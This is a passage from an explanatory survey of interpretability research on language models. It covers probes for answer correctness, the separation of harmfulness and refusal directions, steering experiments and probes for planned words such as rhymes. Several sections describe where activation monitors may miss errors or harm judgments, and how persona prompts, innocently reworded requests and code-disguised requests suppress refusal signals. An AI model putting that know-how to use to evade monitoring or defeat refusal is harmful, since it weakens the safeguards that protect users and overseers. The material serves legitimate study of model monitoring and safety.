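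They paid special attention to what they call exact answer tokens, the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". They used another language model to identify these tokens. The table shows AUROC for two of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct first and Llama-3-8B-Instruct second. The top row uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens as a measure of the model's confidence, without a probe.

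| What the detector reads | Trivia | Common sense (Winobias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| State at the final prompt token | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| State at the last exact answer token | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| State at the last generated token | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |

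Orgad and colleagues found that the correctness signal is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model begins its response, peaks at the exact answer and partly returns at the end. This held in nearly all the models and datasets they tested.

At the end of the prompt, the model hasn't written an answer yet, so a probe can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. To do this, the probe may only need to detect the kind of question the model tends to get right. Predicting success is related to decoding the upcoming answer from the state, but doesn't require it. Since all replies to a question start from the same state, a probe there can't distinguish a correct reply from an incorrect one.

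Probes at the last generated token did worse than probes at the exact answer in every column, by between 0.02 and 0.18, even though the last token can draw on both the question and the whole reply. Evidently, a linear probe at the end of the reply can't read everything the model computed at the answer. A monitor that reads only the last generated token will therefore miss some errors that were easier to detect at the answer.

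### Question-anchored and answer-anchored signals

"Columbia" is a correct answer if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, but not if it asks for the capital of North Carolina. The output of a probe that assesses correctness should therefore depend on the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that it often changes little when the question does.

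They used 12 models and four datasets of factual questions. They identified the key words of each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", then blocked attention from all later positions to these words, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an example question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question had little effect.

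By this definition, question-anchored verdicts have to react to the blocking, so the division needs other evidence. Two further experiments provide it:

- **Changing the question.** The researchers took correct answers and replaced key words in the question with those from another question, which should make the answers wrong. The probe's verdict flipped much more often in question-anchored examples than in answer-anchored ones.
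- **Removing the question.** They ran the model on the answer alone. Question-anchored verdicts changed substantially, while answer-anchored ones barely moved.

Probes at the final token of the answer, which is the last generated token, showed the same pattern. A second probe predicted each example's group from the unaltered hidden states, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for three of the models.

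Question-anchored examples mostly involved well-known people and places, while answer-anchored examples involved more obscure ones. The models answered the question-anchored examples more accurately. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from patterns in its own answer when it doesn't.

If the probe's classification stays the same without the question, the probe can't be measuring whether the answer fits the question, unless the answer repeats it, as some do. One example begins "It is Columbia" and later mentions the South Carolina State House, so by its last token it amounts to a complete statement that could be true or false by itself. In other cases, the probe may be detecting signs that the topic is unfamiliar to the model, such as a rare name or a vague description. A probe can predict errors well from such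 signs without assessing the answer.

Separating the two groups also improves error detection. For Llama-3-8B on real questions from Google searches, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70. Training one probe for each group and weighting the probes according to the likely group raised this to 0.75. Adjusting the attention from the answer to the question raised it to 0.79.

### How expected the text was

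A truth probe might detect only how probable the text was under the model. After "The city of Paris is in", a good language model assigns a high probability to "France", and true endings are usually more probable than false ones. If the hidden state encodes how well the model predicted the token it has just processed, a probe could separate true from false statements even if the hidden state did not represent truth.

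An experiment described in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests that the state does record this. It used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. If h is the state at token t, the experiment fits a linear map

> w · h + b ≈ the logit that the model gave to token t one position earlier

In the second half of the layers, except the last, the map explained more than 60% of the variation in these logits. Common words tend to receive higher logits, so some of this fit may come from identifying the word rather than measuring surprise. But the result makes the alternative explanation plausible, because truth probes also tend to do well in middle and later layers.

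The most direct test would be to remove this information from the hidden states before training a truth probe. Existing evidence is less direct and is stronger for statements than for answers.

For statements, negation provides a good test. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is still "France", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigned to a statement:

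| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 |

They also trained probes on ordinary text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on plain Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less likely than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized better.

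The data from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad strengthen this argument. About half of their statements about cities are negated, and sAwMIL still classifies nearly all of the statements correctly. A linear probe couldn't do this if the state contained only two relevant facts, how expected the ending was and whether the sentence included "not". An expected ending would have to count towards truth in plain sentences and against it in negated ones, but a linear probe gives a feature the same weight in every sentence. The model must already have combined the two facts, or represented truth in some other way.

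Marks and Tegmark may have observed this combination. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is the opposite of the one for their negations. The two directions are roughly at right angles in the middle layers and align in the later layers. One interpretation is that early layers represent how closely a city and a country are associated, and later layers represent whether the statement is true.

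Their interventions are less convincing on this point because they used only non-negated Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide. The direction for likely text also had a considerable effect there, up to 0.70, although probes based on it were poor at classifying truth in general. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

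The confound is more serious for the model's own answers. At an exact answer token, the model is processing a token it generated, and the logit it gave that token is a measure of its confidence. Luo and colleagues compared their ordinary probe with the lowest logit in the answer. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, how much the probe improved on the logit depended heavily on the questions. Both had an AUROC of about 0.87 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the probe reached 0.83 and the logit only 0.68.

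Two more results from Orgad and colleagues fit the confidence explanation. Most probes did better than chance on datasets they weren't trained on, but they rarely beat the lowest logit in the answer, except when the datasets required similar skills, such as two sets of trivia. The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes were good at recognizing questions to which the model gave many different answers (AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognizing those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). The states therefore reveal more about whether a model is unsure than about whether it is confidently wrong.

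Confidence can't fully explain the success of these probes. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose one of the 30 answers to each question. A probe that detected only how expected an answer was would tend to choose the most common one. But their probe helped most when the model had no clear preference for the correct answer, and in some of these groups accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from how they defined the groups, since the model's usual answer there is often wrong. But accuracy also rose overall on all three tasks tested. The probe also can't have succeeded by recognizing easy questions, because it was choosing among answers to the same question.

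### Truth probes and the three accounts

A probe that detects truth at the full stop of a bare statement counts against a strict next-token account of the middle layers, because whether Chicago is in Canada has little effect on which word starts the next sentence. It can, however, affect which claims follow. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model quickly memorized individual facts and, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its loss on later tokens.

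Next-token training alone can therefore produce a truth direction, as part of the model's representation of a text's source. An author who places Chicago in Canada is more likely to misplace the next city too, so an assessment of whether earlier statements are true could form because it helps predict later ones.

Steering tests more directly whether truth directions affect the choice of words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the hidden state just before the words that make a statement true or false, for example at the last "in" of "The city of Riga is in". They then compared the effects on the correct ending and on a random ending of the same length. Steering along sAwMIL's direction for true statements affected the two endings differently in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, and steering along the difference in averages did so in 24. The direction therefore influences the next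 word before there is a finished statement to assess.

The plan account explains the signal at the end of the prompt better than the assessment account does, because a forecast of success concerns a reply that doesn't exist yet. The plan account explains little at the last generated token, where the reply is complete. For a bare statement, the only possible plan is a continuation of the text. In the toy model, the feature that marks a statement as false also raises the model's predicted probability of more falsehoods, so it is both an assessment of the statement and part of the prediction of what comes next.

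The best evidence for the assessment account comes from simple factual statements, where probes transfer between topics, work on negated statements and find directions that change later answers. Even so, Marks and Tegmark note that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because none of their statements are controversial. The evidence is weaker for the model's own answers, since much of the signal could come from the model's confidence or the wording of the answer.

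A probe trained only at the final position of Marks and Tegmark's prompt would also be highly accurate, but it would be detecting the reply the model is about to give. In this experiment, a statement that the model treats as true always leads to the reply "TRUE", so even the interventions at the full stop can't completely separate a judgment from preparation for the word that expresses it.

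## Interventions that separate a judgment from the reply it leads to

Researchers can separate a judgment from the reply more cleanly with potentially harmful requests than with factual statements, because a model sometimes carries out a harmful request and sometimes refuses a harmless one, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

In these mistakes, the judgment in Mishra and colleagues' formula for a harm monitor may not match the plan. If the model accepts a harmful request, but the request's hidden state still resembles those of other harmful requests, the state contains something that the reply doesn't reveal.

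### Accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that the models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that normally follow the user's message. Both the last instruction token and the last template token can attend to the whole request, so they asked what changes between the two.

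They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused. The groups in which the model behaved as intended define two clusters of hidden states. For the requests it got wrong, the researchers measured at each layer

> s = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

The two clusters differ in both harm and refusal, so they can't show which of these properties the state represents. The mistakes can:

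| Requests | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the states group by whether the instruction is harmful, as the assessment account predicts. At the last template token, they group by whether the model refuses or accepts, as the plan account predicts. The next-token account also predicts this second grouping, since refusals and acceptances usually begin with different words.

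The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake were grouped by whether the instruction was harmful in all the models. A monitor that reads one token later may therefore measure something other than harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues point out another explanation for the result at the last template token. The model may accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless, and the states at that token would then still be grouped by the model's judgment of harmfulness. To rule this out, they had to change the states.

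### The reply-inversion test

They computed a direction at each of the two positions as a difference between averages:

> harmfulness direction = average state of harmful requests − average state of harmless requests, at the last instruction token
>
> refusal direction = average state of refused requests − average state of accepted requests, at the last template token

In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one to the states of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so we can't tell from a refusal whether the added direction changed the model's judgment or only its reply.

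The reply-inversion test distinguishes an assessment of the input from a prediction of the reply. The researchers describe to the model what the user wants, then ask whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request calls for a word that normally begins a helpful reply.

| Request | Steering | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (make a cake) | none | No |
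| Harmless (make a cake) | towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless (make a cake) | towards refusal | No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | away from harmfulness | No |
| Harmful | towards refusal | No |

Steering towards harmfulness makes the model refuse in an ordinary chat and answer "Certainly" here. A changed judgment of the request can explain both effects, which a push towards particular words can't easily do. The cake example is inconclusive for the refusal direction, because the model would have said "No" anyway. The harmful request is more informative, because steering towards refusal changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while a stronger impression of harm would favor "Certainly".

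Steering changes the model's answer about a request while the words of the request stay the same, which is some of the best evidence for the assessment account. But it doesn't show exactly what the steering direction represents. The direction is an average difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it also includes topics such as weapons and theft, and steering along it may make the model respond as though the user had asked for something else.

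In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected to the word "refusal" in this test. In the ordinary steering experiments, the researchers count a reply as a refusal when it contains a phrase such as "Sorry", but in the inversion test they count the answer "No", which responds to the question. The reader argued that a model that really refused would decline to answer, so the result might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that the direction's name describes what it usually does. They think it mostly carries a signal to produce refusal words, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they would expect the model to decline sometimes and to say something like "No" at other times.

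If they are right, the refusal direction at the last template token captures something closer to a choice of opening words than a plan for the whole reply.

Prompts written to defeat refusal generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. Training a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

### Harm scores before any training

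A direction computed from two sets of requests reflects every difference between them, including wording. One experiment computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished assistant. The harmful requests came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The directions already separated the two with very high AUROC near initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing. Even random weights give different words different vectors, so a probe can separate the collections by vocabulary.

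Rewording the test requests lowered the early scores for some kinds of harm from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The untrained model scored close to chance only on test sets that kept the structure of each harmful request and replaced the harmful content. On those sets, scores rose during training, roughly as expected if the model gradually learns to represent harm.

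The four-group comparison could have a similar problem. If accepted and refused harmful requests come from the same collections, their states may be similar because the requests share a style. This problem is especially likely to affect the state at the last instruction token, because that token varies from request to request, while the last template token is always the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the instruction's last token explained the scores along a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

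This problem affects the inversion test less, because there is no obvious reason why intervening on a direction that encoded only style or final punctuation would turn "No" into "Certainly".

Steering with directions from the later Olmo checkpoints also suggests that harmfulness is only one input to refusal. Adding a direction sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered the refusal rate only modestly from its usual level of about 31%.

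### Partial replications on newer models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated parts of this work on newer models, using matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the harmfulness direction at the instruction token cleanly separated harmful from harmless requests and had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. But when both directions came from the instruction token, their cosine was 0.977, because the sets of requests used to compute them overlapped. A low cosine between directions from different positions is therefore weak evidence for two concepts, since much of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

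The inversion test replicated only in part. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The Llama result then failed a control that compared the direction with random directions of the same strength. There, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and even pushed them towards "safe".

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed harmfulness and refusal directions for models from five families. They report that the two directions are most distinct at the prompt in Llama and Gemma, and less distinct in Mistral and Qwen. But they also report cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 between the directions across most layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, hardly more than in Llama 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers, so how distinct the directions are depends on the layer as well as the model.

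They also looked at three kinds of prompts that defeat refusal in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Prompts that give the model a persona left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, which fits the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found.
- Requests reworded to sound innocent pushed the harmfulness signal below that of benign requests, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Requests disguised as code suppressed both signals.

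The reworded requests don't fit the neat division between the two positions. At the last instruction token, the model apparently didn't represent the request as harmful, so a monitor there had no judgment to detect. At the last template token, the refusal signal was active, but the model complied anyway. The harmfulness signal recovered after the model had begun to comply, and its peak in the reply was about as strong as the peak for openly harmful requests.

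If a model can recognize harm without refusing, linking recognition to refusal should make it safer. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both the harm direction and the refusal direction on harmful requests, and neither on harmless ones. The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell by a factor of nearly five for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so linking the directions may explain only part of the drop.

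Models that don't refuse can also help separate the two accounts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that a linear direction separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including base models and versions altered to remove refusal. A plan to refuse can't easily explain the separation in models that don't refuse, but other differences between the two sets of requests might.

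### How refusal forms at the template tokens

Safety training seems to act most strongly on the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of base models with those of their safety-trained versions and found by far the largest differences in the first few reply tokens. Base models also became much safer when the researchers made their replies start with a phrase such as "I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe if training has only taught it to choose the right opening, and it has to make that choice by the last template token.

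Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tracked how this choice builds up across layers in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score the hidden state:

> refusal evidence = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

They recorded how much each attention step and each MLP step changed this score, then subtracted the average change for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They call this difference refusal writing. They also trained probes to detect harmfulness from each step's output.

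Probes detected harmfulness better from the attention steps than from the MLP steps in all 36 models, especially in early layers. The probes did about as well on base models as on post-trained ones. But the MLP steps wrote more toward refusal after post-training in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models. The median share of positive MLP writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. So post-training seems mostly to teach the model to act on a distinction it could already make.

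The researchers tested this link by patching early attention outputs, which shifted the refusal evidence at the end of the network. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, while resetting the later attention outputs removed less of it.

In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, harmfulness remained decodable throughout the reasoning. MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning turned off, the score at that position was 13.9. Weng and colleagues conclude that refusal writing concentrates at the start of the answer. But their score counts only words that might come next, and in the middle of the reasoning the next word is part of the reasoning. A refusal could therefore already be determined at that point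 without raising the score.

Reblitz-Richardson found evidence that the decision can still change during reasoning. When GPT-OSS's reasoning began with a ready-made argument that a benign request was harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. When it began with the opposite argument, the model complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests that it otherwise consistently refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repetition. In a reasoning model, the state at the end of the prompt may therefore hold a tendency that the reasoning later overturns.

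Hidden states also spread over fewer dimensions at the template token where the prompt ends and the reply begins than at ordinary words. Reblitz-Richardson measured an effective dimensionality between 8.6 and 14.7 at that token in four models, and more than 33 at ordinary words in the three models measured there. Some narrowing is expected because the template token is the same in every chat.

In OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging whether actions are morally right, which fell from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction reduced that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Judgment and refusal are therefore easier to separate by intervention in some models than in others.

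### Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

Attention also lets a model store a judgment at one token and retrieve it only when it becomes relevant. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of this in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, using short stories about two people. For example, John hates parties and Mark loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The researchers measured the logit of "excited" minus that of "nervous".

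The attention heads that contributed to the answer attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To test whether the comma carried information about John's attitude, the researchers replaced the value vectors at the commas with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed, because otherwise the change could have shifted attention away from the commas.

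| Patched positions | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The comma only | −37% |

The comma has no sentiment of its own, yet changing it had as much effect as changing all the words before it.

The researchers then ended the statements of preference with full stops and added irrelevant sentences after them, such as one about a person's red hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the words before them.

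| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops / effect of preceding words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops had 15% more effect than the words they followed. The ratio could have risen because the full stops mattered more or the words mattered less, but either way the model relied relatively more on the summary as the distance grew.

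They found a similar pattern in real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much, although the commas didn't necessarily follow words that expressed an opinion. The commas look less important when measured by the logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed at every token and by 18% when it was removed only at commas. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect on either measure.

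*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) provides broader but less direct evidence. Deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens consistently lowered models' scores on exam questions and a long-text test, even when the deleted tokens were irrelevant to the task. Deletion also makes a text less natural, so it can't isolate stored information as precisely as patching does.

Training may have produced the sentiment representation at a comma as a breadcrumb, because it also helps predict the words that follow, such as "and avoids them". Sentiment is less useful for predicting the next words at a full stop before a sentence about a hat, so its representation there could come from pre-caching or from circuits the model uses for sentiment elsewhere.

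In the story about John and Mark, predicting the word after "very" requires John's attitude but not Mark's, so the hidden state at "very" need not summarize the whole story. If the last sentence were about Mark, the model could retrieve his attitude from the punctuation mark where it is stored. Similarly, in a long request, the model may store a judgment of the harmful part at a full stop several sentences before the end. If it retrieves that judgment only when it begins its reply, a monitor at the last instruction token could miss it.

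## Probes for the coming reply: next words, length and answer

On the plan account, the state at the last template token should contain information about words the model hasn't written yet. Researchers can test this without labels for truth or harm. They let the model write its reply, then train a probe on an earlier state to predict either a word a few places ahead or a property of the whole reply, such as its length. These probes often succeed, but the prompt determines much of the reply, so a successful probe may be detecting features of the prompt rather than a plan.

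### The token after next

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a good model writes "New" and then "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the state at "in" already contains "York". They compared several ways of reading later tokens from a single state of GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. The simplest was a linear map. Their best method copies the state into the last position of a different prompt, at the same layer, and lets GPT-J continue from there. That prompt consists of ten vectors, which they trained to make the continuation match the original as closely as possible.

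This method recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it using counts from a large collection of text, got 20%. The token after next was easiest to recover from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer.

The 48% figure probably overstates accuracy on ordinary text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J's confidence in that token was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. The method also uses information outside the copied state. The token in between, "New", is part of the input, and GPT-J's own layers already encode that "York" often follows it. Linear maps, which use only the state, were correct about a quarter of the time. A more informative baseline would give GPT-J the trained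 prompt and the word "New" without the copied state.

Even a clean result at this distance would be weak evidence of planning. The results of Rofin and colleagues suggest that words a few places ahead are readable mostly because of "breadcrumbs", features the model computes to predict the next word that also carry information about later ones.

### Eight tokens ahead

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) repeated the linear test on three much larger models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They let each model continue passages of general text and trained probes to predict the token one or more places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer did no better than a guess based only on how common each token is.

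This shows that the information is hard to read with a linear probe, not that it's absent. Each probe scored the entire vocabulary, which takes about 1.4 billion weights for Gemma, and the training data came from only 1,000 passages. With more data, the probes might have predicted words slightly further ahead.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict upcoming tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning from a model's hidden states as it reasoned in writing. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. For the smaller model, the network's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy declined for later tokens, except on tasks where the written steps follow a fixed pattern.

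The clearest results came from a task in which the model must decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The smaller model works through the list digit by digit. The probe gave the correct answer probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97 after the last four digits, respectively, so the answer became readable only once the model had reached the end of the list. Without written reasoning, the models scored close to chance on this task, so the earlier states probably contained no answer to read.

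On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe often did better than chance within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost all tasks, its early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to skip the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early states contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned chain of steps.

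They also stopped the model's reasoning and had it answer directly if the probe was confident within the first five tokens. Under the stricter of two thresholds, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on none of the digit-counting ones. Overall accuracy fell by just 0.03 points, but it had little room to fall because the model skipped its reasoning on only 2.8% of questions across all tasks.

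How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on what the task requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured this without probes. They compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and calculated the mutual information between them, which is the amount that knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

> I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

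Here A is a code for the states over the whole prompt in every layer but the last, and B is a code for the last-layer state that produces a later token. The study used small models trained on artificial languages with a fixed grammar and on puzzles that involve finding a path through a network of links. In the grammar task, the information shared by A and B fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens into the continuation. In the path puzzles, it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate step than for the first. One explanation is that the model works backwards from the goal.

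On puzzles with two correct paths, the prompt states also shared more information with the correct path the model didn't take than with an incorrect path. The ratio was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. So the models had apparently computed more than the reply they gave. But the measure covers all prompt positions together, and a model that spreads its computation over the prompt may hold little of the result at the final position.

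### A word that determines the next one

A model sometimes has to choose a later word to choose the next one. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen3 models on several hundred such sentences. To count as planning, they require that a representation of the later word cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning).

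The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Larger models did better when "an" was correct, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. In a related task with sentences about dogs and other animals, the small models wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb, which shows that their problem wasn't a lack of knowledge.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the planned word inside the models using transcoders, which replace each feedforward step with a large set of features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. At the last token of the prompt, "is", they often found features for accounting. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in sentences where the model had been right. Where the model had been wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, but amplifying random active features did not.

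The accounting features promote "an" mostly through other features that promote the word. When the researchers amplified the accounting features while holding all other features fixed, the effect on "an" became much weaker. The accounting features' own alignment with "an" in the unembedding therefore can't explain most of the effect.

This is good evidence that the state at the final position contains a word beyond the next one and that the model uses it. But it doesn't count against the next-token account, because the model needs "accountant" to choose "an", so training only on next-token prediction would encourage this. Evidence that the state contains a later word that makes no difference to the next token would separate the accounts.

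### Rhyme

Rhyming couplets come closer to such a case. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the second line can start in almost any way but has to end in a rhyme such as "night". At the line break, the model has read the whole first line and is about to write the first word of the second, much as it is about to begin its reply at the last template token.

Ma and Rui had the models complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In general text, probes predicting a word that far ahead had done no better than predictions based on word frequencies. In the couplets, probes at the line break did far better than that, and in the larger models they also outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage over the first word grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter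 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

They then tested whether the models use what the probes had found. They took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched the states from one into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

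| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the state at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break gained it. They traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, while patching the entire state at the best single layer changed it in 63%. These figures come from only five pairs of first lines, but steering on a larger set of couplets showed the same contrast between the three large models.

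In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme could be read from the hidden state at the line break, but replacing that state had almost no effect. These models can look up the last word of the first line when they need it. In smaller Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that signal the approaching end of the second line. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings in the rhyming sound. Amplifying them early made the models rhyme more than two words too soon, and suppressing them mostly prevented rhymes.

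They also looked for backward planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyming sound and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that the best of them normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. The steering also changed earlier words in the second line. To test whether the model had chosen those words to make the new rhyme easier to reach, the researchers removed the last word from each steered line and from the original one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. It succeeded about equally often. The models used a target sound, but there was little sign that they built the line around a particular word.

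Claude models seem to use a planned rhyme to choose earlier words too. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" shaped a whole line about hunger. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B shows no sign of doing so.

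Even in Gemma, the state at the line break may contain a constraint taken from the input rather than a chosen word. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with the other first line as a success, so a model that had stored only the sound "-ear" would pass. That sound would still be a feature of the reply beyond its next token, as the plan account predicts, but it would specify little about the reply.

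### Plans that the model rebuilds

A model that describes a picture has to select what to mention next and keep track of what it has already mentioned. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text. The pictures were strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?"

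One experiment patched the hidden state at the colon just before the answer from one run into another with a different picture and question. The runs were paired so that each kind of information the state might hold would produce a different letter. If the state held the answer, the model would give the letter from the first run. If it held only a location, the model would give the letter at that location in the second picture.

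| Patched layer (of 36) | Typical answer | What the state at the colon contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | the second run's own letter | nothing that changed the answer |
| 23 to 29 | the letter at the first run's location in the second picture | a location |
| 30 and above | the letter from the first run | the answer |

As in the arithmetic example with Claude, the same position holds an intermediate result first and the next token only later.

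Some questions had several correct panels, and the model had to list all their letters. The state at the comma after each letter recorded how far along the strip the model had got. Patching that state into a run where the model had not yet written anything made it skip a panel in 91% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model works out its progress anew at every token, from the words it has already written. It can't pass the record along from answer to answer, because whatever it computes in one layer can reach later positions only in higher layers, and it would soon run out of layers.

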